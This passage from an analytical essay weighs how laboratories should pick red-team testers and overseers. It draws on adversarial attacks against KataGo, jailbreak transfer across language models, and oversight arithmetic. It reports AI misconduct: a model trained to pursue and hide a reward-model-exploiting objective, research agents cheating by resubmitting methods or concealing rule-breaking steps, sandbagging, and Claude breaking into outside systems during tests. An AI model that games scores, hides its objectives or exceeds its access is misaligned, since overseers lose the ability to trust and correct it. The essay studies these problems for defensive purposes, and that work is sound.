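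- Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which members of a stereotyped group and outsiders rated the same conversations, and the members rated them as more harmful. This is a direct comparison, but of judging and not of finding. A higher rating isn't automatically a more accurate one, though members have better reason to know what an insult means.
- In another study they cite, medical professionals who joined the red teaming of healthcare systems identified serious clinical risks that the technical teams had overlooked. That is what the fifth view predicts. To know whether doctors are better testers overall, we would also need to count what the technical teams found and the doctors missed.

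Some developers already collect part of the information a comparison would need. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people and asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it as a hobby, or hunted security flaws full-time for reward money. Most of those invited had some experience. But all three answers describe skill at attacking rather than subject knowledge, so a chemist who had never tried a jailbreak would have counted as new. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employee red teamers know little about law, ethics, history or linguistics.

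### A trial that would settle it

The spreadsheet experiment is a good template for a trial, which would need four groups: people who know only the subject, people who know only how to attack language models, people who know both, and people who know neither. Everyone would test the same fixed version of a model, with the same instructions, pay and hours, and a cap on attempts so that nobody could win by running an automated script.

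Researchers cannot randomly assign people to become doctors, so doctors may differ from other testers in patience or general ability. Researchers can get around this by having each expert test two subjects. Suppose doctors and tax lawyers all look for faults in a model's medical and tax advice. If each profession finds more faults in its own subject, knowledge of the subject must be helping, because the same people did both tasks. If long training hides faults, as the second view holds, each profession should do worse on its own subject.

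However, the organizers could randomly assign half the domain experts to spend a week learning to attack models before they start. If the first view is correct, this training should close much of the gap between them and the attack specialists.

Scoring would need as much care as recruitment. Because models answer partly at random, the organizers should repeat each attack and record how often it works. They should count variations on one idea as one weakness. Judges who know the subject should then rate how much harm each weakness could do, without knowing who found it. Planting some faults in advance, as Galletta and colleagues did, would also show what every group missed.

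The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of one group and 40% of another would find a serious weakness, each group would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person in four such groups worked 20 hours at an average of $50 an hour, pay alone would come to about $320,000. That is a lot for a university department, but only slightly more than the prize money in Gray Swan's latest contest.

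## Do the discovered weaknesses survive repair?

Such a trial would be worth running only if the weaknesses it found lasted. If one patch could remove them, experts would lose little by missing them. Chess offers some evidence that such weaknesses don't last, because anti-computer play faded as programs improved. In Go, researchers have tested whether weaknesses survive repair by training new attackers against repaired versions of KataGo.

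### One flaw that a rule removed

KataGo's tendency to pass too early was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent it, which only slightly weakened KataGo's play. With the rule, KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it, when both used 2,048 visits per move. The rule applies however the attacker arranges the stones, so no variation of the attack would work.

To fix the ring weakness, KataGo's developers used training examples instead of a rule. From mid-December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which an attacker was already carrying out the ring attack. Two copies of KataGo played on from these positions, which gave the network training it had lacked. The developers kept the share small to protect KataGo's normal play.

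By May 2023 this seemed to have worked. The new KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits. Even with no search, it won 94% of the time, according to the researchers' web page *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about half as many as the original training. The adversary recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits and won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

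### Three kinds of repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of protecting a Go program. After each repair, they trained new adversaries with the method that had produced the original one.

The KataGo team made one repair itself. When Go players online found other rings that fooled the program, the team added them to the starting positions for self-play, and the share of games that began from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. After a year of this training, a new ring attacker still won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, the KataGo team added positions from that attack too. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that built bigger, longer rings, and it won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network.

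Another attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and the attacker sets up the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. A person would connect the two stones. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a mark on each move the rule forbids. This "gift" attack won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 or so at which KataGo becomes superhuman, but it did worse against deeper search.

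For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues put the unrepaired KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo until it won most games or ran out of computing budget. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker, which was trained against it, won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits.

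The team also trained a new attacker that was not used in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on ring attacks, and it also developed a ring attack. After using less than 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, this attacker begins by getting KataGo to form bamboo joints, a shape that is often efficient in normal games because it connects stones strongly.

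The last repair replaced the network's design. David Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional network passes information between neighboring points. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and they estimate it played as well as top human professionals at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which hadn't trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An attacker given further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. So the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. The team suspects self-play is the cause.

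| Repaired program | New attack | Wins, by visits per move | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine-round KataGo | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
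| Nine-round KataGo | Ring, newly trained attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The compute figures for each attacker include the training of any earlier attackers it was built on. The transformer's attacker appears to have used a lot of compute relative to its target because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the original adversary to beat it took about 409. The attacker that beat the May 2024 KataGo had used 3,671 GPU-days, but only 293 of those were added to the earlier attacker's training. Someone who had kept the earlier attacker could therefore beat KataGo again with less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

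### Fixing an example and fixing a class

Let $A$ be the set of all ring attacks, and let $w(a)$ be the share of games that attack $a$ wins. An attacker needs only the best one, so the program's weakness to rings is

$$W = \max_{a \in A} w(a)$$

Suppose there are 100 kinds of ring attack and each wins 90% of the time. If training stops 99 of them completely, the average success rate falls from 90% to 0.9%, but $W$ is still 90%. The developers may think they have nearly finished, but an attacker who finds the remaining kind will win as often as before.

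The rings in these attacks all look much the same to a person, and the defense is always to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring itself. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular sizes and shapes of ring without learning what they have in common. The training did change a relevant part of the network. When Wang and colleagues compared a repaired network with the old one, they found the clearest changes in a few signals that also changed when they recolored one stone to break a ring.

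In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. A shortage of attacks to learn from therefore held back the repair, which is an argument for having good testers. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone is attacking it, much as Libratus did overnight.

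### Newer Go networks

A later design does better against the original adversary. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They took 24 published games in which the adversary had set up a ring, and had the adversary play on 30 times from each ring position. It succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary games, so a repair of this kind need not reduce playing strength.

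But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. KataGo's May 2023 network had passed a similar test almost perfectly, and then lost nearly half its games to a retrained attacker. So the 24% is probably closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

KataGo itself gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. Those claims are about average performance, and the earlier transformer is a reason not to assume that ring attacks have stopped working. Nobody appears to have published results for an attacker trained against the new networks.

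### Attacks that carry over between language models

Repairing one language model doesn't protect the others, and attacks often work on several. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organizers of the 2025 agent challenge selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten tries they succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were just as vulnerable, although neither had been in the contest and the attacks had not been designed for them.

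These rates are high partly because the organizers chose attacks that had already worked, so the pattern of transfer is more informative. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, with little changed except the harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Blocking it in one scenario would not have fixed the broader weakness.

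General progress did not remove the problem. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. Similarly, KataGo could use a lot of search and still lose. All these models are now more than a year old.

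Deliberate training against attacks has achieved more. After OpenAI trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate of one type fell from over 95% to under 10%. If each try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker needs $1/p$ tries on average, so the average rose from about one try to more than ten. A person typing by hand would notice the difference, but it might not slow a script much.

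Reusing a known attack is easier than finding a new one, but there is less evidence about how much effort finding one takes. Matt Fredrikson thinks models have become much harder to break since 2024. That is one insider's impression, though it fits the lower success rates in contests against the strongest models.

### Where the skeptic has a point

The repairs did increase the compute needed to attack KataGo. The original adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. By May 2024, an attacker starting from scratch needed 3,671 GPU-days, about 65% more, for a 75% win rate. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, also says that attacks had become harder to carry out. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

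Most people who use KataGo will also never encounter the flaw. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he had a two-stone handicap, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the match 2–1, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. For a professional who wants a strong study partner, this result is much more relevant than Kellin Pelrine's wins with the ring attack.

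A repair can even make the system worse for a user who will never face an attacker. After nine rounds of attack and defense, KataGo lost 66% of its games against the unrepaired version when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 rating points.

How much a weakness matters depends on whether anyone gains by triggering it. A player gains little by beating KataGo with rings. An applicant may get a job by hiding instructions in a CV, so that weakness matters even though ordinary CVs never contain such text.

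### Testing the repaired system

The simplest check after a repair is to run the old attacks again. KataGo's May 2023 network would have passed that check with 50 wins out of 50. Repeating old attacks is still worthwhile because it shows whether a later update has undone a repair. But someone also has to attack the repaired system and adapt to its defenses.

Some of those testers should be new. Tseng and colleagues trained several attackers starting from earlier ring attackers, and all of them kept using rings. The gift attack came from an attacker that started from the original adversary before it had settled on rings. People may get stuck in the same way, like the chess players who kept looking at the squares for smothered mate, but nobody has tested this on people who attack machines for a living.

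The attacker that had been through every round was better at beating KataGo when KataGo searched more. It still won 42% of its games against the nine-round KataGo at 65,536 visits, while the newcomer had almost stopped winning at 4,096. A developer who replaced all the old testers would have learned that the repaired program was easy to beat when it searched little, and might have concluded that more search made it safe.

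## Does skill at attacking a system make a good overseer?

A developer that has found people who can break its repaired system may also want them to oversee the system's daily work. But a tester needs only one success in many attempts, while an overseer has to judge every case, and both false alarms and misses count as errors.

### The same 1,000 outputs in two jobs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 10 of them are bad, all because of the same weakness. A tester who recognizes a bad output only half the time still has a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.5^10), and one may be enough to expose the weakness. An overseer with the same recognition rate would let five bad outputs through on average.

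Now suppose a better reviewer catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. This reviewer catches 9 of the 10 bad outputs, but also flags about 50 of the 990 good ones. So only 9 of about 59 alarms are true, or 15%. If a share $b$ of all outputs is bad, and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones, then the share of alarms that are true is

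$$\frac{cb}{cb + f(1-b)}$$

Catching all 10 bad outputs would raise the share of flagged outputs that are bad to only 17%. Wrongly flagging 1% of the good outputs instead of 5% would raise it to 48%. An overseer of a mostly reliable system therefore has to be very good at recognizing acceptable work. Attacking systems gives people little practice at this, because a tester who wrongly suspects a weakness usually loses only the time it takes to check.

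Suppose an attack specialist would catch all 10 bad outputs but wrongly flag 20% of the good ones. The specialist would catch one more bad output than the first reviewer but raise about 149 more false alarms. The specialist is the better choice only if missing a bad output is more than 149 times as bad as checking a good one. This might be true of laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, but probably not of restaurant recommendations. Nobody appears to have measured whether attack specialists really flag this many good outputs.

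### An audit of one guilty model

An exercise at Anthropic in 2025 came closer to oversight than most red teaming does. Samuel Marks and colleagues describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide this. It also exploited flaws from the documents that it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

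Four teams of researchers then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They did not know its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model to see how it behaved, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. Skill at attacking was therefore useful, but attacking was only one of their methods. Access probably mattered a lot too, although only one team had restricted access, and we can't rule out that it was weaker or unluckier than the others.

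An overseer must also clear models that are sound, and the exercise didn't test this. All four teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, and none received a normal model. We therefore don't know how often such a team would wrongly report a hidden objective. The teams also consisted of AI researchers, so we can't tell from their results whether attack specialists make better auditors than domain experts do.

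### Judging research that nobody has carried out

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. There is no answer key for such proposals, so the study first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with one another.

They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

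The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person, preferred the same one an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time.

Fable 5's score of 60% is only narrowly above chance on a test this small. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the expected best score would have been about 60%. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which suggests some real ability. The other 18 models scored within the range that random guessing could produce.

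The models struggled partly because of biases unrelated to research. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on that.

The researchers' own record is less impressive than it looks from the 77%. Before discussion, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, and those were fewer than a fifth of the total. Requiring a gap of two points then removed more of the close calls.

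Agreement is also not the same thing as being right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently picks it with probability $a$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 53% would then mean that each researcher was right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean that each was right 87% of the time. If the researchers share the same mistaken beliefs, the true figures are lower, because they will agree on wrong answers too. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

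Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. These mistakes are fairly easy to correct. But more careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

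A laboratory that asks one expert to approve a research plan may get a decision that an equally qualified colleague would reverse. Researchers in this field rarely get the quick, clear feedback they need to develop reliable intuition, because projects take months and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out. The comparison with the models somewhat favored the people, who could talk to a colleague before settling on their scores.

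### Research that a computer can score

Models do much better at research when there is something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do their own research on how to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

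Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training the small model and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and code, so they could build on whatever had worked, but they could not see the test questions.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then carried out each one as written. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

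The scoring made it hard to succeed on the first try. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They then took the geometric mean over three to five tests, which multiplies the results together, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero overall. An agent that got a zero could look at the separate results and fix the weak spot, but the human researchers got only one attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

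The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, whereas humans proposed about four ideas for each. Even if the agents' and humans' ideas were equally good on average, an agent would have had the best idea for a given failure about 97% of the time, and agents would have won on all seven failures about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, for much the same reasons.

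Another part of the study is harder on the experts. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. When a program can test 150 methods in two days, an expert's sense of where to start seems to be worth little, at least on problems with good tests. (Both sets of agents had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people.)

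The experts' judgment may matter more in deciding what to measure. When the agents worked toward a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. Someone has to notice that one test of deception is too narrow and decide which others to add. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

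The agents themselves needed an overseer. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their runs and excluded about 38 (2.4%) for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. If the reviewer from the invented example had checked these runs, catching 90% of the cheats and wrongly flagging 5% of the other runs, the reviewer would have raised about 34 true alarms and 78 false ones.

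### Two amateurs with three computers

A chess tournament is often cited as proof that people can supervise machines well without being experts in the subject. In June 2005 the chess server Playchess held a tournament that let players use any help they liked. Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated just under 1400, won it under the name ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of the grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player facing that gap is expected to score about one point in 300 games.

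Garry Kasparov, who had started this kind of computer-assisted match, made the result famous in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He attributed the win to the two amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten strong computers playing alone and, more remarkably, strong players with machines but a worse process.

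Reports from the time confirm his basic facts. The winning team had no titled players and used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and the help of a colleague rated above 2600. The special chess computer Hydra, which had entered on machines with 16 and 32 processors, was eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

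The winners, Cramton and Stephen, described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer possible moves, based on their own experience or on what the programs agreed on. Each analyzed different lines, and when one found something strong, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They said they knew how each program evaluated certain kinds of position, and that they could see past the limit of its search. They used the same knowledge as anti-computer players, but to decide when to trust their own programs.

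Their account also gives a lot of credit to opening preparation, which Kasparov's summary leaves out. In the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between computers. Their 16th move, which Stephen had found in a correspondence game, gave Dobrov difficult problems. By then Dobrov had used several minutes, while the amateurs had more time than they started with, because each move added a few seconds to their clock. On move 23 they rejected the move that nearly all their programs ranked first. A few moves later Fritz rated their position as slightly worse, but they went on to win.

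That was the only decisive game of the final; the other three were draws. They had nearly lost an earlier match, and said that one of their positions in it was probably lost. On June 15, with four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet. The quite different lesson drawn four days later rested on one game.

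By 2005, the best chess programs were stronger than any person. If most teams followed roughly the same advice from them, a grandmaster's skill would add little, and an amateur team could win without a better process than everyone else's. Nobody recorded how the losing teams worked, so Kasparov's claim that their process was worse is based mainly on their losses.

Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ZackS had to get through a qualifier and several rounds against strong opposition. ChessBase reported that Cramton also reached the final of the eighth event in the series. But the later winners don't suggest that amateurs had a lasting advantage. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed the leading chess engine Rybka, won the third event. He also won the sixth, with the International Master Iweta Rajlich (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). A 32-processor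 machine playing on its own came first in the main stage of that event and sixth in the final.

The tournament does support the narrower lesson that people who know how their machines go wrong can sometimes improve on the machines' advice, even without being experts in the subject. It is the best evidence here for moving someone with a tester's knowledge into an overseer's job. Cramton and Stephen also had to judge well throughout a game, as an overseer does, because one bad move could lose it.

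But they had help that many overseers lack. They could compare two programs' evaluations within minutes, and at the end of each game they learned whether their choices had worked. The researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* had no such result to learn from, and knowing more about how language models fail would not have shown them which proposal was better.

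## How a laboratory can choose testers and overseers

Suppose a company is eight weeks from releasing a medical model that will answer questions from patients and pharmacists. It can afford a few testers now, and later a few overseers to check samples of the model's answers. Researchers have directly studied only some of the decisions the company faces, so it will have to make the rest using arithmetic and common sense.

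### Which failures to look for

The company should start by writing down the failures it fears, because a wrong dose, a leaked patient record and a fault that appears only after 40 messages call for different testers. CSET calls such a description a threat model, and compares the choice of testers to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault, it gives the testers staff files, since lockpicks would only make them look suspicious.

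The testers' software can also limit what they find. A CSET researcher examined 18 tools that can test a model directly. More than half used an AI system to judge the model's replies, and none had a built-in way for people to judge them. Testers who can't program have to use whatever interface comes with a tool. So a company could recruit pharmacists and then give them software that makes little use of what they know.

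Another problem is that vague aims can lead testers to search too narrowly. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Developers often asked for any "harmful" behavior, hoping for variety, but some testers with little time kept returning to one area where the model was easy to provoke. This is fairly good evidence for telling testers which specific failures to look for. But a later simulation with AI attackers also got good results from very broad instructions, so the company might let one or two testers look wherever they like.

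### Three experts or a mixed team

Suppose the medical model has one weakness of each of three kinds. A subject error is a wrong answer that takes medical knowledge to recognize. A safeguard failure lets a user get something the model should refuse, such as another patient's record. A rare-sequence fault appears only after a long and unlikely series of messages. The chances below are invented:

| Tester | Subject error | Safeguard failure | Rare-sequence fault |
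|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Attack specialist | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Search program | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the testers' finds are independent, a team misses a weakness only when every member misses it. The chance that a team finds it is therefore

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance for team member $i$. Adding up the chances for the three weaknesses gives the expected number of finds:

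| Team | Subject error | Safeguard failure | Rare-sequence fault | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three domain experts | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| Two domain experts and a search program | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 1.83 |
| One of each | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.97 |

The third expert adds little because the first two already have an 84% chance of finding the subject error. Replacing that expert with a search program raises the expected total by more than half.

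The company may care more about a wrong dose than about a leaked record. If a subject error matters $w$ times as much as each of the other two weaknesses, the three experts do better when

$$0.936w + 0.201 > 0.658w + 1.315$$

which means that $w$ must be at least about 4. That is possible in medicine, where a wrong dose can kill someone.

But three doctors who went to similar medical schools don't find errors independently, because they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each doctor has a 95% chance of finding an error in the half of the subject errors that their training covers well, and a 25% chance in the half it neglects. Each doctor still finds 60% on average, but together they find 79%. Their expected total falls from 1.14 to 0.99, and subject errors would have to matter about 8.5 times as much as the others for the doctors to be the better team. If the doctors always found exactly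 the same things, the mixed team would be ahead on all three kinds of weakness, and so would be the better choice under any weighting.

Search programs can also find the same weaknesses as one another. An expert and two search programs would make 2.02 finds on average if the programs worked independently, slightly more than a team with one tester of each type. If the second program found only what the first had found, the average would be 1.56. Most of the programs that attacked KataGo repeatedly found attacks involving rings, so a second program is most useful when it is built differently from the first.

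Real experiments support the general idea. Nielsen's students, for example, mostly noticed the same problems. But nobody has measured chances like these for language models. A company could start to estimate its own by recording who found each weakness and who looked for it but missed it.

### Screening testers with planted faults

CSET lists education, career experience, research impact and reputation as signals that can help in recruiting testers, but calls them noisy. A laboratory that relies on them can miss good testers, such as the lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original Arena.

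A trial task comes closer to measuring the job. The company plants faults in a model and counts how many each candidate finds in a fixed time. Galletta and colleagues did this with spreadsheets, and Anthropic did something similar when it trained a model with a hidden objective for four teams to uncover. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of a similar exercise, which compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (a model deliberately performing worse than it can). So planting faults in language models is practical, but nobody has shown that people who find planted faults also find more unknown ones in a new model.

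The faults should match the failures the company fears, and at least some should appear only when a candidate steers the model into them. The company can also avoid inventing new faults by reusing an older model whose weaknesses it has since fixed and never made public.

Short trials are unreliable. Suppose one candidate finds 60% of faults in the long run and another finds 30%. If the trial has ten equally difficult faults, the weaker candidate will match or beat the stronger one about 12% of the time. With 30 faults, this falls to about 1%. A trial of that length could take days, so the laboratory should pay candidates for it.

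Credentials are still useful for deciding whom to invite. Judging by the accountants in the spreadsheet experiment, a pharmacist will probably find more wrong doses than a programmer. The organizers can then use the trial to choose among the pharmacists. They should also give credit for real faults they didn't plant, since the company is hiring people to find those.

### Screening overseers

Overseers need a different trial, because someone who rejects every answer would catch all the planted errors. The trial should mix bad answers with sound ones and count both misses and false alarms. With $b$ again standing for the share of answers that are bad, $c$ for the share of bad ones caught and $f$ for the share of good ones wrongly flagged, the expected cost per answer is

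$$b(1-c)M + (1-b)fF$$

Here $M$ is the loss from a miss and $F$ is the loss from a false alarm. The laboratory has to take $b$ from daily work, because the organizers of a trial choose how many errors to plant.

Suppose 1% of the medical model's answers are bad. One candidate catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, while another catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%. The first candidate is the better choice if a miss does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is probably true of drug doses, but a company that recommends films should hire the second candidate.

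The trial also needs plenty of good answers. A candidate who wrongly flags 5% of good answers has a 36% chance of flagging none out of 20, and would then look perfect. With 100 good answers, the same candidate has only a 4% chance of flagging one or none.

People may also check answers more carefully during a trial than they do after reviewing hundreds of routine answers. The company should therefore keep planting a few errors in the overseers' daily work and make sure that none of these errors reaches a patient.

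UK AISI has checked an automatic overseer for both kinds of mistake. It built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it missed cheating by running it on cases that people had identified. The institute still treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound. Cases that people have found are a poor guide to cases that both people and the monitor miss.

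Anthropic has had a similar problem searching its own records. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

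The known incidents served as planted errors, but there were only four. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the wider search after it knew about these incidents, which further weakens the check.

### Access, time and pay

Fairly good evidence supports giving testers generous access. Fan Hui and the shogi professionals found faults in programs after playing them for weeks. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the only team that failed was the one with restricted access.

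Testers' access to a model depends on who they are. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds usually had strict time limits and could only send the model messages. Handpicked experts had more time, and some had a version of the model without safeguards. When experts explore a risk in more depth than a crowd does, their greater access may be part of the reason.

For the medical model, generous access could mean several weeks with a version that doesn't change, plus a second version without safeguards so that pharmacists looking for wrong doses don't have to spend time getting around refusals. The attack specialists need the version that the public will use, because they are testing its safeguards.

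Paying the same prize for every weakness draws testers to the easy ones. If an easy weakness takes an hour to find and a hard one takes 20, a tester who gets $100 per find earns $100 an hour on easy ones and $5 an hour on hard ones. The laboratory would have to pay $2,000 for a hard one to match the hourly rate for easy ones.

Paying testers an hourly wage, with a bonus for serious new weaknesses, avoids most of this problem. Testers who find nothing should get the same wage and report what they tried, because the company needs a record of failures to estimate anyone's success rate. An open contest with prizes is still a cheap way to find talented people whom nobody would have invited. Nobody appears to have compared ways of paying red teamers, so this advice is less well supported than the advice on access.

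### Judging severity and deciding when to stop

The people who rate a weakness shouldn't know who found it, and they need enough time. At DEF CON in 2024, judges worked nonstop through the weekend to assess every report by hand (CSET, 2024). Each subject needs more than one judge, as the chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 showed when they disagreed.

Judging severity also takes more than technical knowledge. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events and examines who gets to define problematic behavior and whose interests the tests protect. A pharmacist might approve a correct answer that a frightened patient would misread, so patients should be among the judges of a medical model.

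Testing often ends because the time runs out. Feffer and colleagues propose that organizers decide before they start how much risk they will accept. To apply such a limit, the company needs an estimate of how many weaknesses remain, and it can borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ weaknesses, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

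$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and a second team finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain.

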